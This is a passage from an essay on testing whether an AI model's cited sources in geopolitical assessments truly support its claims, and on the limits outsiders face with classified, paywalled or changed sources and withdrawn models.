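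For a single memo that a person will read closely, checking support and searching for contrary evidence is a better use of time than testing whether the model relied on its citations. That test is worthwhile when a model will repeatedly update an assessment with little human review, or when a major decision depends on one citation. In either case, the prompt can let the model name its own memory as a source, as Wallat and colleagues suggest. The analyst can then treat any statement attributed to memory as unsourced until someone finds evidence for it.

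### What outsiders cannot check

Testing whether a model relied on a source requires the text the model read, and readers of geopolitical assessments often can't get it. A reader without clearance can't check whether the secret intercepts behind the Chinese ship report support the identification of the cargo, or remove them and ask the model again. A reviewer with clearance could do both and report the result without revealing the source. If the identification had stayed the same without the intercepts, the officers would have had good reason to ask where the model got it.

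A paywalled article causes a smaller version of this problem. The model may have read the whole article under a licence or only the headline and first paragraph, and the citation looks the same either way. An analyst with a subscription can check whether the full article supports the claim, but can't test whether the model relied on it without knowing which version the model read.

Pages also change after a model reads them. News sites rewrite stories at the same address, and ministries delete statements. A public archive may have a copy, but it may be from several hours earlier or later, and those hours can matter a great deal during a war. Companies change and withdraw their models too, so a removal test a year later may examine a different model. An organisation that may need to defend an assessment should therefore save the question and the settings along with its copies of the pages,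 and run the removal test while the same model is still available.
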